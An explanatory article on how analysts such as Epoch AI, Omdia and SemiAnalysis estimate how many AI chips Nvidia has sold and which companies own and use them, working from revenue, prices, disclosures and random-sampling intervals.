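# How outsiders estimate the number of AI chips each company owns and uses

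## What do outsiders count, and why must they estimate it?

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon designs its own Trainium chips. Companies install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, where they train AI models and then run them for users (inference). A company's stock of computing power, or "compute", strongly affects how large a model it can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers it can serve. Governments, investors and researchers therefore want to know how many chips each company has.

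Outsiders must estimate how many AI chips each company owns and uses because the companies mostly do not disclose the numbers. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 2026, more than double the figure of a year earlier, but it does not publish how many chips each customer received. Its annual filing for fiscal 2026, the year to January 2026, contains a few hints. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), two unnamed direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of revenue. Nvidia also wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting from its cloud customers. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the non-profit research institute Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

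The labs that develop the models disclose even less. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading lab to have published its capacity over time. It gave the figures in gigawatts of electrical power (0.2 at the end of 2023, 1.9 at the end of 2025), which outsiders must still convert into chips. Developers who give their models away disclose little more about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform as of May 2026. It cites the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which has widely reported links to Huawei's chips but does not mention them in its models' documentation.

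So outsiders work backwards from whatever does come out: chipmakers' revenue, reported prices, market research, capital spending, power capacity and cloud bills.

### From the factory to the lab

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a packaging process called CoWoS. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU chips, while the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom, so the best financial evidence of Google's chips is in Broadcom's accounts, where Epoch AI looks for it.

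Data centres need complete servers rather than bare chips. Nvidia sells some of these servers itself, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the rest. One 2023 estimate put servers packaged by Nvidia at only a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that took over in 2025, is usually sold as a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Because of these assemblers, Nvidia's list of customers differs from the list of companies that have its chips. Nvidia bills its direct customers, which its *Segment Information* defines as including server makers, distributors, cloud companies and developers of AI models. An indirect customer buys the finished server from one of them. The unnamed buyer that accounted for 22% of revenue may therefore be a server maker that resold all its chips. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in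 Taiwan ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe.

Most AI chips end up with five very large companies, known as hyperscalers: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that together they hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone holding about a quarter of the world total. Neoclouds are smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. There are dozens of them, and CoreWeave is the largest. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for purchases supported by governments outside the United States, but companies seem to own most of those chips too.

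The labs are at the end of the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers in 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use their parent companies' chips.

### Four counts of the same chip

Suppose a Blackwell GPU ends up in an Oracle data centre, where OpenAI rents it. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers the chip to its immediate customer, perhaps a server maker. The chip then counts as *sold*, though it may still be in an assembly plant. It counts as *owned* by Oracle when the finished rack reaches Oracle, and as *running* when it starts work. The wait for installation, power and network connections, called the deployment lag, can last weeks or months. Because OpenAI rents the chip, it counts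 among the chips OpenAI *uses* but not among those it owns.

Confusing these counts produces large errors. Anyone who adds Oracle's chips to OpenAI's counts this GPU twice, and a table of owners would list almost no chips for OpenAI. The market-research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation before Blackwell) in 2024. According to heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*, it was unclear how many Microsoft would use itself and how many would serve OpenAI.

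Published figures also sometimes mix different counts. Epoch AI derives its ownership estimates mostly from chipmakers' revenue, so its "owned" chips include some that are still with a server maker. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, it uses the capacity of data centres already in operation, which covers only running chips. Comparing SpaceX with Microsoft using these estimates therefore slightly favours Microsoft.

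"Used" is also ambiguous. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. There are arguments for and against counting those chips towards the lab's total, and Epoch AI estimates that the choice can change a lab's figure by around 10–25%.

### Adding up different chips

A count of chips says little when one model is several times as fast as another. Estimators therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares peak speeds:

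H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP per second)

A teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. The H100 peaks at 1,979 teraFLOPs per second when each number takes up 8 bits of memory. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299, so it counts as 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.66 H100e. Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPUv7, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100e. A company with 100,000 of each chip has 300,000 chips but roughly 396,000 H100e: 100,000 from the H100s, 66,000 from the Trainium2s and 230,000 from the TPUs.

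Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit speed because that format is now common in inference, and in training at the major labs. It uses the 16-bit speed for chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, and in a few cases the choice between the two formats changes how chips rank.

A chip's peak speed comes from its specification sheet, and a chip that spends its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips will fall well short of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by 8-bit speed alone grew 2.6-fold. H100e remains a fair way to compare two stocks of similar chips, but it is a weaker guide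 to how much work two very different stocks can do.

### How random sampling produces an estimate

Suppose a chipmaker earned $10 billion from one chip model, and an analyst wants to know how many of the chips one buyer got. The analyst thinks the average price was between $25,000 and $32,000, the range Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's H100 and H200 in 2024. In this made-up case, the buyer's share of sales is between 18% and 24%.

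A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws a price and a share at random, with values near the middle of each range more likely than values at the ends, and calculates the number of chips from each pair. For example, a price of $27,000 and a share of 22% give about 81,500 chips, while $31,000 and 19% give about 61,300. After many thousands of draws, the median, or middle result, is the headline estimate, here about 73,500 chips. Removing the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results leaves the 90% interval, here about 61,000 to 89,000. This is narrower than the 56,000 to 96,000 range from combining the extremes, because extreme prices and shares rarely occur in the same draw.

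The interval means that the analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the true number lies inside it. This is a judgement, since nobody has sampled actual chips, and it can be no more reliable than the ranges that went into it. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that "some guesswork" goes into them. In its documentation on Nvidia, it calls its widening of one Blackwell price range "somewhat unprincipled". Most of its intervals for chip sales extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the median.

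The method can also account for uncertainty about what a number means. OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or also cooling and other losses in the building. Epoch AI's model uses the first reading in 90% of draws and the second in 10%, which extends the interval downward.

Overlapping intervals mislead many readers. If the made-up chipmaker has a second buyer with a share between 13% and 17%, that buyer's interval runs from about 44,000 to 63,000 chips, which overlaps with the first buyer's. This overlap doesn't mean that the second buyer might well have more chips. The uncertain price affects both counts in the same direction, and if the two shares vary independently, the first buyer has more chips in more than 99 draws out of 100. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own comparisons of chip owners.

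### Who does the estimating

Epoch AI publishes the most complete public set of figures, with separate databases for chips sold, owned and used, and much of its code is open for anyone to rerun. Donations provide most of its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centres. The same list includes work with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the labs whose chips Epoch AI counts, and with the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch AI also holds semiconductor and AI stocks in its reserves. These ties call for some caution, though the open code makes it harder to bias a result unnoticed.

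Omdia sells its research, and only subscribers can read the full reports in its *Data Center Server Tracker*. Its 2024 figures for each buyer became public through the *Financial Times*, but outsiders can't check how Omdia calculated them. Nvidia declined to comment on the figures when *Fortune* covered them in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024).

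SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, publishes a widely read newsletter but offers its detailed numbers separately. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, a workbook sold to institutions, covers 22 chip vendors and more than 60 buyers. The firm's analysts use orders for wafers, packaging and memory to work out how many chips the factories could have produced, then track actual shipments separately and reconcile the two. This takes more work than dividing revenue by price. But the customers include hyperscalers and chip suppliers, so some of the companies in the workbook also pay for it, and the public sees only what the firm chooses to release.

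Analysts at Bloomberg and at banks such as HSBC write for investors. They mainly want to forecast Nvidia's revenue, and they produce estimates of each customer's share or of the price of a server rack in the process. The press or other researchers then report some of these estimates.

The last group is independent authors, many of whom publish on online forums. They seldom have private data, but they tend to lay out their assumptions. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the future of AI, assumes that the world's AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year and that the leading company's share grows 1.5-fold a year, so that company's computing power grows about 3.4-fold a year. A reader who doubts either number can replace it and recalculate.

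These sources are less independent of one another than they look. To divide Nvidia's chips among their buyers, Epoch AI starts from Omdia's and Bloomberg's estimates and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements and the hyperscalers' capital spending. When Epoch AI and Omdia agree about Microsoft, that is partly because Epoch AI used Omdia's number. Epoch AI's price ranges also draw on SemiAnalysis and HSBC. Anyone can rerun Epoch AI's open code, but not the closed research behind some of its inputs.

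## How many chips has Nvidia sold in total?

Nvidia sold roughly 15 million AI chips for data centres between early 2022 and late October 2026. Almost half of that figure comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who announced in October 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Outsiders estimate the rest from revenue and prices, and the total could easily be off by a million or more in either direction.

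Epoch AI takes Nvidia's data-centre revenue, removes the part that didn't come from computing hardware, splits what remains among the chip models, and divides each model's share by its average selling price. It is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other chipmaker, because Nvidia reports so much of its revenue and the result can be checked against Huang's announcement.

### Isolating the revenue from computing hardware

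Nvidia's Data Center business sells all of its mainstream AI chips and has brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024. Epoch AI doesn't count gaming GPUs or chips for self-driving cars, which fall outside this business. The count starts in 2022 because AI chips probably last three to six years, and sales have grown so fast that older chips make up very little of the stock.

Data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment, such as the cables and switches that connect chips. Counting that revenue would inflate the estimate of chips sold, so Epoch AI uses only the revenue that Nvidia labels "compute".

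| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (Feb 2022 – Jan 2023) | $15.0bn | $11.3bn | 75% |
| Fiscal 2024 (Feb 2023 – Jan 2024) | $47.5bn | $38.9bn | 82% |
| Fiscal 2025 (Feb 2024 – Jan 2025) | $115.3bn | $102.3bn | 89% |
| Fiscal 2026, first three quarters (Feb – Oct 2025) | $131.4bn | $111.0bn | 84% |

Epoch AI estimated the 75% for fiscal 2023 because it had no explicit networking figure for that year. Nvidia reported $62.3 billion in data-centre revenue for the final quarter of fiscal 2026, bringing the full-year total to $193.7 billion.

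Nvidia's compute revenue also includes software and its cloud service, DGX Cloud, but these earned only about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI therefore treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware. DGX Cloud adds few chips of its own, because it reportedly runs mostly on capacity that Nvidia rents back from Oracle and the neoclouds.

### Splitting it among chip models

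Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the split from remarks on earnings calls. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025, about a third of its data-centre total. The next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. By October 2025, two-thirds of Blackwell revenue came from the B300, an upgraded version that Nvidia also calls Blackwell Ultra.

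Before Blackwell, the A100 dominated sales until late 2022. The Hopper chips (the H100 and its successor with more memory, the H200) then brought in around 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. Most of the rest came from versions that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China. The A800 and H800 made up about 20% of revenue until the United States banned them in October 2023. The H20, a much weaker Hopper chip, made up about 13% from February 2024 until its ban in April 2025.

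Where Nvidia gave no figures, Epoch AI simplifies by counting the H200 with the H100 and the weaker B100 with the B200, and by setting sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, to zero. Nvidia's commentary can also mislead anyone who assumes that sales change smoothly between its statements. In spring 2025 Nvidia described the transition to Blackwell as "nearly complete", but sales of the older Hopper chips rose the following quarter.

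### What Nvidia charges for each chip

Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, and large buyers negotiate. Epoch AI collects prices from press reports and analysts and sets a range for each chip model. The middle value here is the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product.

| Chip | Period | Price range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–23 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
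| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| GB300 (per GPU) | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

Published prices for the H100 vary a lot, partly because some are for the chip and others are for a server. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that Nvidia charged $195,000 for the eight GPUs in a server, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server came to about $34,000 per GPU. By September 2024 it put the price of the chip at $20,000 to $23,000. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is higher because Nvidia sells some complete servers, which bring in more per GPU than the bare chip, and because the H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than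 the H100. The extra memory adds about $1,000 to the cost of making the chip. If Nvidia kept its usual gross margin of about 75%, it would charge four times that cost, or about $4,000 more per chip.

The evidence for the H20 is more consistent. Reuters reported a price of $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024. A year later, it cited analysts who estimated that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s for more than $12 billion.

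Blackwell is harder to price because Nvidia mostly sells it in racks. The GB200 and GB300 combine every two B200 or B300 GPUs with one Nvidia CPU. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Both figures overstate Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU, because Nvidia counts part of a rack's price as networking revenue and other firms supply some of the components when they assemble the racks themselves. Epoch AI therefore settled on $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU and then widened the range.

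Epoch AI checked this against the price of the GPU alone. Huang had suggested $30,000 to $40,000 in March 2024. A bill of materials, which adds up component costs, gave a production cost of about $6,400. At a gross margin of 75–80%, that implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI trusts this last estimate less than the others because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on this chip.

The GB300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory per GPU than the GB200, which would add around $6,000 to the price at a cost of $15 per gigabyte and a 75% margin. HSBC's price estimates for the two racks differ by 15%. Epoch AI added 10–20% to its GB200 price range for the GB300. Apple paid the highest reported price, $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU including the rest of the rack, but it buys far fewer of these chips than a hyperscaler does.

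### One quarter worked by hand

In the quarter to late October 2025, for example, Nvidia had compute revenue of $43.03 billion and networking revenue of $8.19 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. If 97% of the compute revenue came from hardware, hardware revenue was $41.7 billion. VectorShift's summary of the earnings call puts Hopper sales at about $2 billion and H20 sales at about $50 million, which leaves about $39.7 billion for Blackwell.

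Two-thirds of that, or $26.5 billion, was for B300s, which at $43,200 each comes to about 613,000 GPUs. The remaining $13.2 billion was for B200s, or about 356,000 GPUs at $37,200 each. The $2 billion of Hoppers adds about 78,000 chips at the 2025 price, and the H20s add about 4,000. Nvidia therefore sold a little over a million AI chips that quarter. Epoch AI gets its 90% interval by running the same calculation with the random sampling described earlier.

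Nvidia's quarters don't match the calendar. Its fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the year it ends in, so most of fiscal 2026 fell in calendar 2025, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026). The labels confuse even specialist outlets. For example, the headline of TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) refers to what Nvidia calls the third quarter of fiscal 2027.

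Epoch AI converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters into calendar quarters by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. About 26 of the 91 days in the fiscal quarter that ended in October 2025 fell in October. Roughly 280,000 of the 970,000 Blackwells sold that quarter therefore count towards the last calendar quarter of 2025, and the rest count towards the one before. Sales were rising, so the true number for October was probably somewhat higher.

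Quarters of unequal length also distort growth rates. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the January quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%.

### Two average prices for Hopper

Huang's announcement in October 2025 came with a revenue figure. The 4 million Hopper GPUs had earned Nvidia $100 billion, excluding China:

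$100 billion ÷ 4 million = $25,000 per GPU

This is the best direct evidence of what Nvidia charged for any of its AI chips, but it conflicts with Epoch AI's own split of revenue by chip model. Multiplying each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's share gives about $126 billion in total, or $31,500 for each of 4 million GPUs. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would have bought about 5 million GPUs, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million.

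Several things could explain the missing $26 billion. Some of Epoch AI's Hopper total is revenue from the L40, since Epoch AI set that chip's sales to zero. But one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2–3 billion for 2023, and Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that they came near $20 billion. Another part is revenue from the other components in servers. An eight-GPU H100 server sells for about 38% more than its GPUs alone, but Nvidia seems to have packaged only about a fifth of these servers, which puts the other components at less than 10% of its data-centre revenue. Even at 10%, they would account for less than $13 billion of the $126 billion, and Huang should arguably have included them in his Hopper total anyway.

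Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the A100 or Blackwell, although Nvidia's comments on those splits were fairly specific. Or software and cloud services may have earned more than the 1–4% of compute revenue that Epoch AI allows for.

Of these explanations, only rounding could explain the whole gap by itself. If Huang rounded both numbers to one significant figure, $126 billion would become $100 billion, and 4 million could stand for anything from 3.5 to 4.5 million. Dividing $126 billion by that range gives an average price of $28,000 to $36,000. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 somewhat above what the press reports suggested, to allow for server revenue and Huang's unit count.

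### Testing the model against Nvidia's count

Epoch AI compared its results to October 2025 with Huang's numbers:

| Generation (outside China) | Nvidia's count | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The close match on the total is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had already used Huang's figures to set some of its prices. According to its January 2026 changelog, a bug in its code had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices, which pushed the estimated number of Hoppers above what Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the Hopper total back almost to where it had started.

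Blackwell is the fairer test, and the model's estimate falls short by almost half a million chips. Epoch AI suggests that the model may have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. That would explain part of the gap, since the 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8 billion, enough to buy roughly 210,000 Blackwells. Cheaper versions of Blackwell may explain some of the rest, because the model prices every chip as a GB200 or GB300, while standalone B200s and B300s cost slightly less and the B100 less still. But Nvidia seems to sell most Blackwells in 72-GPU racks, which limits how much the cheaper versions can explain.

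Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high. Its estimate of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s corresponds to about $100 billion of revenue at its middle prices. If that money bought 3 million GPUs, the average price was about $33,000, at the bottom of the GB200 range. Epoch AI decided not to resolve the difference because the results were close enough for a model that also has to cover future chips.

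### Why "6 million Blackwell" means 3 million

Huang's slide gave the number of Blackwell GPUs as 6 million. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, pieces of silicon that work together, and Nvidia counted each die as a GPU. The small print on the slide reads "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". By this count, a rack that Nvidia sells as having 72 GPUs has 144. Everyone else counts packages, as Nvidia does in the names of its racks, so 6 million becomes 3 million.

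Prices confirm that the 6 million figure counts dies, of which each full Blackwell GPU has two. If Nvidia had sold 6 million full GPUs for about $100 billion, each would have cost less than $17,000, roughly half the lowest price any analyst reported. Counting 6 million full GPUs would also double the estimated computing power, since the speed on the specification sheet is for the whole two-die package.

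It also rules out rounding as an explanation for the gap in the test. Epoch AI's 2.54 million GPUs would be about 5.1 million dies, and a chief executive presenting sales figures to investors would be more likely to round down than up.

This ambiguity persists. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress announced that Amazon would deploy 2 million more GPUs by mid-2028, but she did not say whether she meant packages or dies.

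### Does Nvidia still separate compute from networking?

Since the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia has divided its data-centre revenue by type of customer. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise" covers everything else. The split helps show who bought the chips but not how many were sold, because the revenue from both groups also includes networking equipment.

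For a while, Nvidia still shared the old split between compute and networking revenue informally. w.media's *NVIDIA reports record US $81.6 billion in revenue* put compute revenue for the April quarter at $60.4 billion "under the previous structure". According to moomoo's *Nvidia Q1 FY2027 earnings conference call*, Nvidia gave analysts the two numbers "for your models". In August, Kress told analysts only that networking revenue had grown by 18% over the previous quarter. That implies it rose from $14.8 billion in the April quarter to about $17.5 billion in the July quarter, which leaves about $71.5 billion for compute.

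Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of this to Hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion to the rest. If networking kept the one-fifth share of data-centre revenue it had in the two previous quarters, compute earned about $86 billion.

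| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2bn | $43.0bn |
| January 2026 | $62.3bn | about $51bn (assuming 82%) |
| April 2026 | $75.2bn | $60.4bn |
| July 2026 | $89.0bn | about $71.5bn (from networking growth) |
| October 2026 | $107.6bn | about $86bn (assuming 80%) |

The method still works if Nvidia doesn't publish the split between compute and networking revenue, but analysts have to guess it. Each percentage point of error in the networking share would shift the October 2026 estimate by about $1.1 billion, or 25,000 GB300s. An analyst who kept using the 84% compute share from a year earlier would count about 100,000 chips too many in that quarter. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about prices. It would matter more if Nvidia also stopped giving growth rates, because networking's share of data-centre revenue has been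 changing, rising from 16% in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026.

### Adding the year to October 2026

In the four quarters after Huang's announcement, Nvidia's data-centre business earned $334 billion, more than the $309 billion it earned in the previous fifteen quarters combined, so any total that stops at October 2025 is badly out of date.

Compute revenue for those four quarters was about $269 billion. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that about $20 billion of the latest quarter's revenue came from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Subtracting 3% of the other $249 billion for software and cloud services, treating the rest as Blackwell sales, and dividing by Epoch AI's GB300 price range gives between 4.9 and 6.4 million GPUs, with 5.6 million at the middle price. If Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are too high, as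 the test suggests, the true number is towards the upper end of that range.

Vera Rubin revenue is harder to convert into a chip count, because Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price (Blackwood 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin data centre, against $25 billion for Blackwell. She also said a planned 4.25-gigawatt site would hold about 1.5 million GPUs. Together these figures imply about $113,000 per GPU, but that includes CPUs, networking and a separate accelerator from the chip company Groq, so the GPU itself must cost less. $20 billion would have bought about 180,000 Rubin GPUs at $113,000 each, or about 410,000 at the top price for a GB300. The real number is probably between the two.

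Adding these to Huang's 7 million gives between 12 and 14 million Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Nvidia also sold about a million H20s in 2024, according to analysts cited by Reuters, and about 400,000 more in spring 2025, when H20 revenue was $4.6 billion. The A100 and the earlier Chinese versions add roughly another million. Licensed sales of H200s to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July 2026 quarter, too little to change the result. The total is about 15 million chips, including a few that companies have since retired. It doesn't show how many are running or how many were smuggled into China.

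Dividing revenue by a GPU price will become less reliable because Nvidia is selling more things that aren't GPUs. Kress put sales of its Grace CPU at more than $5 billion over twelve months and expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. Nvidia has also begun to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum income in return for a share of what they earn above it, which could eventually bring in billions of dollars without any chip sales. Nvidia will also raise its prices in the quarter that starts in February 2027. In August, Kress forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, and Shilov reported that Nvidia raised its forecast for that year in November. Because of the higher prices, the number of chips sold will probably grow by less than revenue.

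## Which companies bought Nvidia's chips?

Microsoft buys more of Nvidia's AI chips than any other company. It accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in both 2024 and 2025. Meta came second in 2025 with about 13%. Amazon and Google accounted for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%. Microsoft's figure is the best supported. The others could be off by several percentage points, and nobody outside Nvidia has a full list of the smaller buyers, whose purchases have grown fastest in 2026.

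### Who is "Customer A"?

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer, so Nvidia uses labels such as "Customer A". The two customers that made up 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026 were probably server makers. According to Epoch AI, around 20% of Nvidia's revenue that year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and Epoch presumes that a large part of this came from Foxconn, which assembles servers. Dell and Supermicro are also large direct customers.

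A hyperscaler can therefore be one of Nvidia's biggest buyers without appearing on the list. If Microsoft orders some racks through Foxconn and others through Dell, its purchases appear under two anonymous customers, combined with those of Meta or Oracle.

Nvidia uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate how much its indirect customers buy. It says that some of these customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue, but does not name them. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's executives use these estimates when they tell investors how much the hyperscalers buy. The hyperscalers' direct purchases alone could hardly make up half of Nvidia's revenue, because so many chips pass through server makers.

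### What Nvidia tells investors about its largest buyers

Until early 2026, Nvidia gave the share of its largest buyers in occasional remarks with changing labels. Epoch AI collected the remarks and worked out which companies each label probably covered:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's label | Share of data-centre revenue | Companies probably covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
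| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | just under 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

The 50% figures from before and after the change of label are not comparable, because the earlier ones leave out Meta, which rents out little computing power and is not a cloud provider. If the four clouds bought about 50% in mid-2025 and Meta bought another 10% or so, the five together bought about 60%, and their share had fallen by January 2026. Nvidia said that its other customers had led the growth that quarter.

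In May 2026 Nvidia replaced these remarks with the regular split between Hyperscale and its other data-centre customers. On Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress defined Hyperscale as public clouds and consumer internet companies. She named no companies, but the definition covers Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle as public clouds and Meta as a consumer internet company. Gizmodo suggested that Nvidia wanted to show investors worried about its dependence on a few buyers that its revenue was more diverse than they thought.

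Nvidia also published the split for earlier quarters, and then revised it in August after moving one company into Hyperscale because of "a change in their business model". The two versions differ a great deal:

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale, Nvidia in May 2026 | Hyperscale, Nvidia in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $19.1bn (54%) | $19.9bn (56%) |
| April 2025 | $17.6bn (45%) | $22.3bn (57%) |
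| July 2025 | $23.9bn (58%) | $24.2bn (59%) |
| October 2025 | $30.3bn (59%) | $35.1bn (69%) |
| January 2026 | $33.8bn (54%) | $42.2bn (68%) |
| April 2026 | $37.9bn (50%) | $43.1bn (57%) |
| July 2026 | – | $48.7bn (55%) |

Nvidia's filing of 17 November 2026 reported $60.1 billion of Hyperscale revenue for the quarter to October, which was 56% of data-centre revenue. According to secwatch.observer, the other group's revenue rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion. That growth rate matches the August version of the split, which put the group's year-earlier revenue at $16.1 billion. The May version put it at $20.9 billion, which would make the rise only 128%. The company that moved between the two versions is therefore still in Hyperscale, and the 56% covers at least six companies.

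The apparent trend also depends on the choice of quarters. The investor Tunguz showed the hyperscalers' share falling from 59% to 55% between July 2025 and July 2026, but in the August version it first rose to 69%. The share then rose slightly again in October 2026.

### The company that Nvidia moved

Subtracting the May version from the August version shows that the moved company spent $6.1 billion in fiscal 2025, $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026 and $5.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Its fiscal 2026 purchases were about 9% of data-centre revenue, about the same share as Amazon's and Google's.

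Nvidia has not named the company. According to Channelchek's *Nvidia's Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth*, the investor Gene Munster thinks it is SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The change of business model would fit SpaceX. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reported that quarterly revenue at SpaceX's AI division had more than tripled in a year to $2.56 billion, helped by deals to host computing for other companies.

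The purchases also came in bursts: $4.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025, $0.3 billion in the next and $4.8 billion in the one after. A company filling a few enormous sites would buy this way, while a large cloud company buys more evenly. Omdia's count supports the same conclusion. The firm estimated that xAI and Tesla together bought about 200,000 Hoppers in 2024, which would have cost about $5.6 billion before networking.

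Webull reports Munster's estimate that SpaceX accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to July 2026 and about 3% in the quarter before. The moved company accounted for 6.3% in that earlier quarter, so either Munster's 3% is too low or he has the wrong company. SpaceX still seems the most likely candidate.

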